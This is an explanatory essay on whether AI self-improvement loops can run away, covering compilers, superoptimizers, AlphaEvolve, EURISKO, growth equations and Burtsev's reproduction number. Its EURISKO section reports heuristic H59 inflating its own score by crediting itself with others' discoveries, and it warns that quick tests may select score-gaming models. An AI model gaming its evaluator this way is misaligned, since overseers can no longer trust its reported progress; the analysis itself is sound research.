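In the second row, the specializer specializes itself for one particular interpreter. The result is a program that can specialize that interpreter to any given source code, which makes it a compiler. In the third row, the specializer specializes itself for interpreters in general, which produces a program that turns any interpreter into a compiler.

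It is natural to ask whether a fourth step would produce something better still. Write spec(p, s) for the result of specializing program p to the fixed input s. The compiler generator G is spec(spec, spec), so for any program p, G(p) = spec(spec, p). Applying G to the specializer therefore gives

G(spec) = spec(spec, spec) = G.

The generator reproduces itself exactly. Neil Jones, Peter Sestoft and Harald Søndergaard built a working version in Copenhagen in the mid-1980s. Each projection saves work by doing in advance what the previous program did on every run, and after the third, no such work remains. Lars Ole Andersen and Carsten Gomard showed in 1992 that standard specialization methods can speed up a program by only a constant factor for a given fixed input. Specialization removes repeated work but doesn't find a fundamentally better algorithm.

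### Searching for the best program

An ordinary optimizing compiler applies a fixed list of improvements, so it rarely finds the best possible program. A *superoptimizer* instead searches for the best one. Massalin's Superoptimizer (1987) tried every sequence of machine instructions, starting with the shortest, until it found one that did the same job as a given program. It ran each candidate on a few test inputs, which quickly eliminated nearly all the wrong ones. For the function that returns −1, 0 or 1 depending on a number's sign, it found four instructions with no conditional jumps, using arithmetic tricks that a programmer would be unlikely to think of.

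Unlike a compiler, a superoptimizer can produce better output if it runs faster, because it can search further in the same time. But even a large speedup extends the search only slightly. Suppose there are 100 possible instructions for each position in a program. There are then 100ᴸ programs of length L, and a machine that tests a billion a second needs 17 minutes to test every program of length 6, 28 hours for length 7, 116 days for length 8 and 32 years for length 9.

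The length the search can cover grows logarithmically with its speed. Making the search s times faster adds log s / log 100 instructions, so a hundredfold speedup adds one instruction and a twofold speedup adds about 0.15.

Suppose an engineer makes a superoptimizer twice as fast and then applies it to its own code. Suppose also, generously, that each extra instruction of reach makes its code 10% faster. The doubling adds 0.15 instructions of reach, which makes the superoptimizer 1.4% faster. That speedup adds another 0.003 instructions of reach, which makes it another 0.03% faster. Even if the rounds continue forever, the total speedup is only 2.03 times, including the original doubling. To keep the gains from shrinking, each extra instruction of reach would have to make the superoptimizer a hundred times faster.

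These numbers apply to exhaustive search, which later superoptimizers avoided. STOKE, which Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken presented in 2013, starts with a program and makes random changes to it. It usually keeps changes that improve a score combining correctness and speed, but sometimes accepts a worse version because that can lead to a better one later. A separate method then tries to prove that the result is equivalent to the original program. On one cryptographic routine, STOKE found code that was 16 instructions shorter and 1.6 times faster than GCC's best, without trying most programs of that length.

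A good guide can therefore help more than a faster machine. If a superoptimizer could rule out all but 10 of the 100 instructions at each position, it could cover length 12 with the same number of candidates it now needs for length 6. Without the guide, covering length 12 in the same time would require a machine a trillion times faster.

### From AlphaDev to AlphaEvolve

In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev learned to write machine code by playing a game in which each move added an instruction and correct, fast programs earned rewards. It found a way to sort three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18. The maintainers of LLVM's C++ library adopted its sorting routines, which were up to 70% faster on very short lists but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. These routines made many programs faster, but there is no evidence that they made AlphaDev better at finding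 algorithms.

AlphaEvolve came closer to forming a loop. As described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a collection of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. Those scores determine which programs the model works from in later rounds. The evaluator is the verifier in this loop, and AlphaEvolve can only work on problems for which someone can write an evaluator.

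Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve the training of Gemini, the language model that AlphaEvolve relies on. According to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made an important *kernel* (a small, heavily used piece of code) 23% faster. This reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It cut the work of optimizing a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

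Why did a 23% speedup become a 1% saving? The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the general explanation in 1967. If a fraction f of the total time goes to one part of a job, and that part becomes s times faster, then

new time / old time = (1 − f) + f/s.

This is *Amdahl's law*. If a 23% speedup means that s is 1.23, the saving is f × (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.187f. A 1% saving then implies that the kernel took about 5.3% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that much.

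Each further 23% speedup of this kernel would save less, because the kernel would already be taking less time. The second would save 0.81% of the original training time and the third 0.66%. The savings shrink by the same factor every round, as in the halving loop, so their total converges. AlphaEvolve could get around this limit by speeding up other parts of the training process. If it made every part 1.23 times faster, the whole process would be 1.23 times faster too. But any part that can't be sped up limits the total speedup. If that part takes a tenth of the original time, the total speedup can't exceed tenfold.

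The 1% saving also doesn't measure how much better AlphaEvolve became. For this loop to sustain itself through training time alone, the 1% saving would have to lead to a version of AlphaEvolve that could find another saving of at least 1%. Google DeepMind doesn't report a measurement of this. The saving in expert time may matter more, since it lets researchers try more ideas, but how much that speeds up AI research as a whole is a separate question.

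### A proved limit on matrix multiplication

Most of the computation in training a language model is matrix multiplication, so the speed of the fastest possible algorithm for multiplying matrices may limit how much a code optimizer can speed up training. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks of larger matrices, then to blocks within those blocks, lowers the total to about n^2.81. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any algorithm can get arbitrarily close to as the matrices grow.

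AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Applied recursively, it multiplies n-by-n matrices in a number of steps that grows as n to the power of about 2.79. Other methods, useful only for extremely large matrices, had already lowered this exponent to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. It can't be less than 2 because the product has n² entries.

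In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026) traces how it came about in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI reported an exponent below 2.258 in late September, and the bound reached 9/4 in early October. Three researchers then showed that this kind of argument could go no lower. The November proof rules out a lower exponent by any method. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to compress a certain network of small calculations again and again. Another theorem sets a minimum on the resources such a network needs, and repeated compression would eventually go below it, so no such algorithm can exist. OpenAI checked the value of the exponent in the proof checker Lean.

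Few limits on self-improvement are this precise. No AI system, however intelligent, will find an algorithm with a lower exponent. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications, and OpenAI's lower bound implies that every method needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions. Better algorithms can therefore reduce this count by at most a factor of 2,000.

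The practical limit could be much tighter, because the result concerns growth as matrices become very large. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit algorithm with an exponent as close to 9/4 as desired, but calls it "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gives another. The lower bound is also very weak for small matrices. For 4-by-4 matrices it is only 12 multiplications, fewer than the 16 entries of the product, so it can't show whether AlphaEvolve's 48 is close to the best possible.

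The limit is also specific to exact matrix multiplication, and a proven limit on one task constrains a self-improvement loop only while the loop depends on that task. A developer could still speed up AI by using less precise arithmetic, building faster chips, or designing a model that needs fewer multiplications for the same performance.

### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO in the late 1970s and early 1980s to improve its own methods, which no ordinary compiler does. It grew out of an earlier program, AM. AM started with about a hundred simple concepts from set theory and used some 240 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, to look for interesting new concepts. One was to look at the extreme cases of any interesting idea. AM rediscovered the prime numbers and several well-known conjectures, but its discoveries then dried up. Lenat thought this happened because its heuristics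 suited set theory and didn't change as the program moved on to other subjects.

EURISKO could therefore also study and rewrite its own heuristics. Some heuristics created or changed others, and EURISKO gave each heuristic a worth score that affected how often it used that heuristic. The program's best-known success came in a national tournament for the science-fiction game *Traveller*, in which players designed fleets of warships within a fixed budget. EURISKO won in 1981 with a fleet of many slow but heavily armoured ships, and won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules.

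Lenat examined the results as the program ran and removed bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win. The loop included a skilled person, so EURISKO's success is weak evidence for unaided self-improvement.

EURISKO also had trouble judging its own improvements. One new heuristic, H59, quickly rose to almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that it searched for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of heuristics credited with them. It had made EURISKO no better at finding anything. H59 shows how a loop can fail when the thing it is improving can also change the verifier.

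EURISKO eventually stopped finding new ideas too. Lenat and John Seely Brown argued in 1984 that AM had worked partly because its concepts were short Lisp programs, in which a small change often produced another meaningful mathematical idea. Small changes to a heuristic rarely produced another good heuristic unless it was written in an equally suitable form. That year Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down a large body of common-sense knowledge by hand, because he had concluded that programs like EURISKO had too little knowledge to keep learning.

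### Is AI like a compiler?

In essays from late 2008, Yudkowsky argued that an optimizing compiler gains speed only once when it compiles itself, because the faster version still makes the same optimizations. EURISKO got further because it could change its methods, but its improvements led to too few further improvements. He thought an AI that could redesign all of its own thinking would be different because each improvement could help it find the next. He expected such a loop to either stall or keep accelerating.

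Yudkowsky is right that compilers are poor evidence against Good's argument, because Good's machines get better at design and GCC does not. But compilers and EURISKO don't support the argument either, because their loops stopped. Evidence that a more capable system would keep improving has to come from more capable systems.

The comparison with a compiler works best for improvements that only make an AI model more efficient to run. If engineers make a model twice as fast without changing its calculations, it gives the same answers as before, just as stage 2 of GCC produces the same code as stage 1. The comparison is imperfect even here, because researchers can use the extra speed to have the model try more ideas. The model is then more like a superoptimizer, and the gain depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

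The comparison fails when the new model is better and not just faster, because it then proposes different code. Google DeepMind notes that human engineers rarely edit low-level GPU instructions because compilers have usually optimized them heavily already. By working on these instructions, its AlphaEvolve system still made FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, up to 32.5% faster. Code can therefore be made faster than it is at a compiler's fixed point, and a better language model may find improvements that neither the compiler nor an older model could.

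A compiler that edits its own source code would be a closer comparison. In the GCC loop, stage 3 equals stage 2 because nobody changes S between rounds. GCC has improved over the decades because programmers kept changing S, and an AI system that writes the training code for its successor takes over part of their work. Such a system no longer has GCC's reason for stopping after one round, but it could still stall if useful edits become harder to find, as they did for EURISKO, or if the edits affect only a small part of the job, as with AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup.

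Checking the edits also becomes harder. A computer can time a kernel and check its output in moments, which is why AlphaEvolve works so well on kernels. Finding out whether a new model is a better AI researcher can take months of work on problems whose answers nobody knows. If developers rely on a quicker test instead, they may select models that, like H59, are good at getting a high score.

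## How strong must feedback be for growth to run away?

Unlike a compiler, an AI system that improves may also get better at finding the next improvement. Whether growth then runs away depends on how strongly the rate of progress responds to capability. The simplest model expresses that strength as one number, the *growth exponent* p:

dA/dt = kA^p.

Here k sets the overall pace, and doubling capability multiplies the rate of progress, dA/dt, by 2^p. If p is 0, capability has no effect on the rate. Doubling capability doubles the rate if p is 1 and quadruples it if p is 2. Economists derive p from assumptions about researchers and ideas, but for a given p the equation has the same solutions whatever those assumptions are.

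### A date for infinity

To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^p and integrate from the starting capability A₀. For any p other than 1, this gives

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) − (p − 1)kt]^(−1/(p−1)).

When p is below 1, the bracket grows and capability rises roughly as a power of time. When p is exactly 1, the solution is exponential growth, A₀e^(kt). When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks at a steady rate. It is also raised to a negative power, so capability becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at

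t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1)).

This is the model's finite-time singularity. The table shows loops that start at 1 with k = 0.1.

| p | Growth | A at t = 10 | A at t = 50 | A at t = 90 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 2.25 | 12.3 | 30.3 | None |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.72 | 148 | 8,103 | None |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 2.87 | 1,024 | 10 billion | t = 100 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Infinite | – | – | t = 10 |

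At t = 10, the loops with p = 0.5, 1 and 1.1 are at similar levels, and the last two differ by less than 6%. By t = 90, the loop with p = 1.1 has reached more than a million times the level of the exponential loop (p = 1).

The singularity occurs because each doubling takes less time than the last. With p at 2, capability takes 5 time units to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 units. The waiting times halve here, as the gains do in the halving loop. With p at 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before.

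Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects capability to become infinite. He treats the predicted date of the singularity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then. The date can still be a good estimate of when a loop would reach a very high ceiling. With p at 2, for example, capability passes a million only 0.00001 time units before the singularity.

But the date is very sensitive to p. In the example, it is 100 when p is 1.1, 200 when p is 1.05 and 1,000 when p is 1.01. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that this makes the expected wait infinite for anyone who cannot rule out values of p just above 1, even if a singularity is certain. For one illustrative set of beliefs about AI research, they find that if p is above 1, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and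 7% of more than ten.

### A test for any kind of feedback

Feedback need not follow a power law. Suppose only that the rate of progress is some function f of capability, so that dA/dt = f(A). Where f(A) is 5 points a year, the next point takes about a fifth of a year. Adding up 1/f(A) over every level on the way gives the total time for the climb. The time from A₀ to infinity is therefore

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

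Capability has a singularity if this integral is finite (Ord's "blow-up condition") and f is positive at every level from A₀ upwards (the "positivity condition"). For a power law, the integral is finite exactly when p is above 1, for the same reason that gains of 1/n^1.01 have a finite total while the total of harmonic gains grows without bound.

The positivity condition matters because a level where f is zero is a fixed point, and capability never gets past it, however steeply f rises on the other side. If f is small but still positive over some range, the singularity is only delayed. Suppose f(A) is 0.1A² everywhere except between 10 and 20, where progress slows to 0.01 points per time unit. A loop that starts at 1 takes 1,000 time units to cross that stretch and only 9.5 for everything else, so it reaches a singularity at t = 1,009.5. During the slow stretch, an observer could reasonably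 conclude that the loop had stalled.

Chance doesn't change the test much. Li and colleagues model improvements that arrive at random moments, at a rate that depends on current capability. If each improvement raises capability by the same proportion, and the rate either always rises or always falls as capability grows, the same integral determines whether capability becomes infinite, and chance affects only when that happens.

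The date of the singularity is hard to forecast, even for someone who knows the model exactly. With p at 1.39 and improvements that each double capability, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the middle 90% of outcomes run from 2.1 to 7.1 times that doubling time. As the singularity gets closer, the range narrows in months but not as a proportion of the time left.

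### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law model, any growth that is faster than exponential has a singularity. Other kinds of feedback break this link. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = kA log A,

where log is the natural logarithm and A starts above 1. The percentage growth rate is k log A, which rises without limit as capability rises, so growth is super-exponential. To solve the equation, write u for log A. Then du/dt = ku, so u grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential:

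A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt)).

This is finite at every date. The integral test gives the same result, because the time needed to reach level A is proportional to log log A minus its starting value, which grows without bound as A increases, though extremely slowly.

Growth without a singularity can, for a time, be far faster than growth with one. Take two loops that start at A = 10, one growing at a rate of kA log A and the other at kA^1.1, with k = 0.1. At t = 50, the A log A loop has reached about 10^148 and the A^1.1 loop about 200,000. Yet only the A^1.1 loop becomes infinite, at t = 79. The A log A loop grows faster at every capability level from the start up to about 3 × 10^15, so the other loop's singularity depends entirely on its growth above that level.

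Ord suggests that progress could follow A log A if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the total grows, because they can use one another's results. The benefit to each would have to grow with the logarithm of their number. This rule may seem even less likely than exponential growth, which requires p to be exactly 1 in the power-law model, because A log A falls between A and every higher power of A. Ord attributes that impression to assuming a power law in the first place. But he accepts that the case is narrow, since progress would no longer follow A log A if ideas had almost any tendency to get harder to find. The range of such cases becomes much wider if each round of improvement takes time.

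A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence of a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure of capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than exponential growth, but the measure remains finite at all times. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that people often call such growth a singularity anyway.

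### Can limited resources rule out a singularity?

Jafari and colleagues use the integral test to compare capability with the resources that produce it. They assume that progress is never faster than the product of two factors:

dA/dt ≤ Φ(A) × R(t).

R(t) is the rate at which the available power, memory and bandwidth let machines process information. Φ(A) is how effectively a system of capability A turns that processing into further capability. Dividing by Φ(A) and integrating up to time t gives

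∫ dA/Φ(A) ≤ ∫ R dt.

The right side is the total supply of resources up to time t. If the integral of 1/Φ(A) up to infinity diverges, a singularity, where capability becomes infinite, would require an infinite supply.

The bound correctly rules out a singularity, but it doesn't rule out the explosion that Good described. Suppose Φ(A) = A, capability can grow by at most 10% a year at first, and resources double every year. The bound then allows capability to grow 88-fold in five years and about 10^64-fold in ten.

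The bound also depends on two assumptions. One is that resources stay finite over any finite period. This is a safe assumption about the physical world, but it can fail in a model where AI helps build its own hardware. In one of Jafari and colleagues' case studies, capital and computing power become infinite by a certain date. They conclude that capability still has no singularity if its own feedback exponent is 1 or less. This is a mistake because they also assume that progress is at least proportional to a supply whose total becomes infinite by that date, so capability must become infinite too.

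The result depends mostly on the other assumption, about Φ, which amounts to assuming that capability would not run away if resources were fixed. If Φ(A) were A² instead, the model could still produce a singularity in a data centre with constant power. Power limits how much information the machines process each second, but not how much a cleverer system learns from it. People who expect better software alone to cause an explosion reject the assumption about Φ, so a cap on power does not refute their view.

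Jafari and colleagues also give a condition under which a singularity must occur. If progress is at least kA^p whenever A is above some threshold, with p greater than 1, then in any loop that passes the threshold, A becomes infinite no later than the power-law equation predicts. But the condition doesn't ensure that a loop reaches the threshold, and for a loop that starts below it, their formula gives a negative waiting time.

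### What does A measure?

The value of p depends on what A measures, which has not been specified so far. Let B = log A. If dA/dt = kA, then dB/dt = k, so the same progress has p = 1 when measured by A and p = 0 when measured by B. Other changes of scale have smaller effects. If instead B = A², a p of 2 becomes 1.5 and a p of 1.1 becomes 1.05.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, deliberately measures capability on a logarithmic scale. For each task in a fixed set, he takes the logarithm of the factor by which the lowest cost of completing it has fallen, then averages the results. If those costs halve every year, measured capability rises linearly, while the number of tasks a dollar buys rises exponentially. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that the level of AI technology "has no natural units", so researchers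 can estimate only certain ratios of elasticities from data. Jafari and colleagues, by contrast, state that their exponent stays the same under any rescaling of test losses that preserves their order. That claim cannot be right, because with a single test such a rescaling can replace capability with its logarithm, which would change the exponent.

Taking logarithms neither creates nor removes a singularity, because A passes every finite level by a certain date if and only if log A does. Ord concludes that researchers can use either a measure or its logarithm to determine whether a singularity exists. The singularity may be much harder to see on the logarithmic scale, though. In the example with p at 2, when only a hundred-thousandth of the wait remains, A is 100,000 but log A is 11.5.

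Other changes of scale can create a singularity where nothing remarkable happens. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of making an error in each hour of work, and that chance falls by one percentage point every month. The average time between failures is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine, and infinite after ten. This is exactly hyperbolic growth with p = 2, although reliability has only risen steadily from 90% to 100%.

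Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics for an infinity that results from the choice of measure. The equations first used for black holes, for example, contain an infinity at the event horizon that disappears in other coordinates. METR's time horizon for AI models could produce a similar infinity. Ord points out that an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in METR's tests, at any length. The system could still be poor at learning from few examples or at having original ideas. Because the time horizon measures how long a system can work rather than how quickly, it is also little help in predicting whether the next round of research will be faster.

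Efficiency could become infinite in a growth model while broader capability levelled off, because even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at work that has no clear way to score the results.

### What a finite record can and cannot show

Even if researchers agreed on a measure and knew f exactly for every level reached so far, they could not tell whether a singularity lay ahead. The time spent on those levels is finite, so the integral test depends only on f at higher levels. The same record is consistent with f staying constant from now on, which gives no singularity, and with f growing as A², which gives one.

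World population shows how this can go wrong. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola, with p at about 2, to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. They dated its singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the stated margin of error was five and a half years. The equation's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. A hyperbola with that singularity that passes through 3 billion in 1960 reaches 6 billion in late 1993, when half the time is left, and 12 billion in 2010. But the population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. People chose to have fewer children, and the data up to 1960 gave no reason to expect that.

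Measuring p directly has the same problem. Researchers can estimate a local exponent, the percentage change in the rate of progress when capability rises by 1%. For A log A, it is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.43 at a capability of 10 and 1.07 at a million. A measurement at 10 would show stronger feedback than in the A^1.1 loop, although only that loop has a singularity. Tadepalli therefore defines a software intelligence explosion by what happens as capability grows without limit, and distinguishes it from local acceleration, which may be temporary. This definition excludes the A log A loop, because that loop's local exponent falls towards 1.

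Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about what data can show. They propose estimating the exponent over a moving window and certifying a loop as safe if the test fails to show a value above 1 and a fitted resource bound passes the integral test. But a noisy test can easily miss an exponent slightly above 1. The fitted bound also covers only capabilities already observed, while the integral test requires it to hold for arbitrarily high capabilities.

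Even detecting acceleration takes a long record. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the starting rate, and only has to decide whether that rate is constant or rising by a known percentage with each improvement. To keep the chance of error at 5%, the observer needs about 69 improvements if each one raises the rate by 1%, and about 319 if each raises it by 0.1%. That would still leave time before growth runs away, about half the expected wait in the 1% case and nearly three-quarters in the 0.1% case. But if the acceleration could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements is enough. Real observers know much less, since they see only occasional model releases and company reports.

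Fast progress is not a reliable sign of runaway growth either. A loop with k = 1 and p = 0.5 reaches 36 at t = 10, while the loop with k = 0.1 and p = 1.1 reaches only 2.87 by then and doesn't take the lead until about t = 47. In Burtsev's more detailed model, too, more staff or computing power can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. He recommends measuring, over several development cycles, how much each improvement raises later research productivity and how quickly further progress becomes harder. This would show whether feedback is amplifying gains at present, but not whether the amplification will last, because in his model it can end as research gets harder.

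Ord still counts a local exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an exponent below 1 as some evidence against one. He also suggests tracking whether the exponent is rising or falling and how far cycle times can shrink.

Local measurements are more useful for forecasting when capability will reach a given level than for forecasting whether it will reach a singularity. Starting from 1 with k = 0.1, a loop takes 23.0 time units to reach 10 if p is 1 and 20.6 if p is 1.1. A forecaster who mistook one loop for the other would be wrong about whether a singularity occurs, but only about 10% off on the time to a tenfold improvement. For a thousandfold improvement the times are 69 and 50, so the error is larger for longer forecasts.

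## Can growth run away if every cycle takes time?

The equations in the last section assume that a gain in capability speeds up research at once. In practice, someone has to test the improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord compares this delay to the one in audio feedback, where a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. These steps are short enough for a smooth equation to describe the howl well. A step in AI development can last months or years, which makes a singularity much harder to reach.

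### Only so many rounds fit before any date

In the last section, the loop with p = 2 and k = 0.1 started at 1 and became infinite at t = 10. Suppose instead that capability changes only once a year, when it rises by 0.1A². It then reaches 6.1 after ten years, 16,249 after fifteen and about 70 trillion after seventeen. Growth is extraordinarily fast, but capability remains finite on every date.

The same holds for any rule that turns one finite capability into another. If each round takes a year, only ten rounds fit into ten years, and ten finite gains have a finite total. Even if each round adds e^A, capability after n rounds is roughly a tower of n exponentials, which is huge but still finite. The cycle time doesn't have to be constant either. If no cycle can take less than a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year, so a singularity is still impossible.

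Doubling times can be misleading here. Between years 16 and 17, the loop above grows about 2.6-million-fold, equivalent to doubling every 17 days. Its doubling time keeps falling towards zero although every cycle takes exactly a year. Ord therefore treats a doubling time that falls towards zero as a sign of super-exponential growth but not of a singularity, which requires the cycle time itself to fall towards zero.

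### The two-condition theorem

How fast must cycle times shrink? Ord's answer is a theorem about loops that improve in separate rounds. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the cycles, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains. Capability has a singularity if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows past every finite number.

A singularity requires the cycle times to have a finite total and the gains to have an infinite total. If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so the gains by then are finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability never rises above its starting level plus that total, however many rounds take place. If both conditions hold, every round finishes by the date T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, and capability passes every finite level by then.

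Ord calls the requirement on time the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. It has the same borderline as the integral test in the last section, so cycle times of 1/n shrink too slowly to meet it, but cycle times of 1/n^1.01 shrink just fast enough.

A loop can't make up for failing one condition by easily meeting the other. One of Ord's examples has no singularity even though every round multiplies capability by 2^A, because cycle times shrink only as 1/n. Another reaches a singularity with cycle times that shrink as 1/n^1.01, although each gain is only 1/n.

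The second loop, though, grows slowly for most of its run. If the first cycle takes one year, capability starts at 100 and gains are 10/n, the singularity comes after about 100.6 years, but capability at year 99 is only a little over 4,000.

### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of vanishing cycle times in 1985. Computer speeds had been doubling at a regular pace, a version of Moore's law. Solomonoff imagined that AI systems took over the research behind this trend. Each doubling of computer speed would then double the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first took two years, the second would take one and the third half a year:

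2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

Computers would become infinitely fast at the end of year 4. After ten doublings, they would be 1,024 times as fast as at the start, with a day and a half to go.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that a singularity doesn't require speeds to grow exponentially. Suppose the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first. The cycles then last 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, and the singularity comes after about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the cycles last 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on. Their total is infinite, so there is no singularity, even though the first two cycles are the same length as Solomonoff's.

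The weak point in Solomonoff's example is the cycle time. The eleventh doubling would have to take 17 hours, including the time to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. Ord adds that sustaining Moore's law has required ever more researchers and capital, so even the early doublings might not speed up this much.

### From human speed to machine speed

If no new generation of chips can take less than three months, Solomonoff's first four doublings still take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months, a 16-fold increase each year. Growth is then exponential, with doublings eight times as frequent as at the start, and it never reaches a singularity.

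Ord expects an intelligence explosion to follow a similar path, in four phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and the percentage growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. As cycle times approach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate set by the speed of machines. Finally, capability nears a ceiling and levels off like a logistic curve.

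The third phase is exponential only because Ord assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth at the minimum cycle time would be linear. If the gains rose more than proportionally with capability, as in the yearly loop above, growth would stay super-exponential. A minimum cycle time rules out a singularity in all three cases.

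Growth can still be fast when every cycle takes time. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would take a year. That could be dangerous even though the growth curve would have the same shape as before.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Ord's theorem concerns whether capability becomes infinite. Burtsev starts from a more practical question: if a lucky discovery puts an AI developer slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed, does that lead grow or fade?

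Two effects pull in opposite directions. Better AI raises the productivity of later research, after a delay of one cycle. But the developer has also used up some of the easier ideas, which makes further progress harder. Burtsev calls the first effect *recursive gain* and the second *frontier hardening*. Only part of the potential gain counts, because some AI-generated work fails testing or never reaches the next system. The *reproduction number* compares what survives with the hardening:

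reproduction number = realized feedback ÷ rate of hardening.

Suppose that making research tasks 1% cheaper raises later research productivity by 1.5% through better AI but lowers it by 1% by using up ideas. The reproduction number is then 1.5. A small lead grows from cycle to cycle if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

The speed of research does not appear in this ratio. Let v be the current speed, g the realized feedback and σ the rate of hardening. A small lead then changes at the rate

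−vσ × (the lead now) + vg × (the lead one cycle ago).

Doubling v doubles both terms, so it can't change which is larger. A company that hires more staff or buys more chips gains feedback faster but also uses up ideas faster. In practice, more computing power might let a larger share of AI-generated ideas through testing, which would raise g. Burtsev's claim holds only while extra resources leave g and σ unchanged.

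This threshold matches the one in the last section. With no delay and constant g and σ, Burtsev's model becomes the power law with p = 1 + g − σ, once we convert capability from his logarithmic scale to an ordinary one. The reproduction number is then above 1 exactly when p is above 1. Without a delay, p above 1 would mean a singularity, but Ord notes that a fixed delay rules one out, just as a fixed cycle time does.

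### Why a loop can cross the threshold unnoticed

The table shows how long a small lead takes to double when the cycle takes six months. In the first row, hardening alone would halve research productivity every year. In the other rows, research is faster but the reproduction number is unchanged.

| Research speed | Reproduction number 1.05 | Reproduction number 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 years | 3.0 years |
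| 10 times faster | 9.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 times faster | 7.3 years | 0.88 years |
| Limit as speed increases | 7.1 years | 0.85 years |

A loop just above the threshold amplifies its gains so slowly that nobody could tell it apart from one just below. At the original speed, a lead would take 27 years to double, and conditions would change long before then.

The last row shows what the delay does. When research is very fast, hardening and feedback come into balance almost immediately, and the lead simply grows by a factor of 1.5 each cycle. Its growth rate approaches

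ln(reproduction number) ÷ cycle time = 0.405 ÷ 0.5 = 0.81 per year,

so it doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.85 years. No amount of extra research speed can beat this. Halving the cycle to three months would halve the doubling time to about 0.43 years.

If the number stayed at 1.5 forever, capability on Burtsev's logarithmic scale would eventually double every 0.85 years. On an ordinary scale, capability would grow as the exponential of an exponential, as in the A log A loop, and would never become infinite.

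### How amplification ends

Burtsev doesn't expect the reproduction number to stay above 1 within any one approach to AI. If the approach has a limit, hardening increases without bound as capability nears that limit, so the number must eventually fall below 1 as long as feedback stays bounded.

He illustrates this with simulations in which a larger share of AI-generated work survives testing as capability rises, but less room for improvement remains. The reproduction number therefore rises and then falls. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, halfway to the limit and superintelligence 80% of the way there.

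| Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
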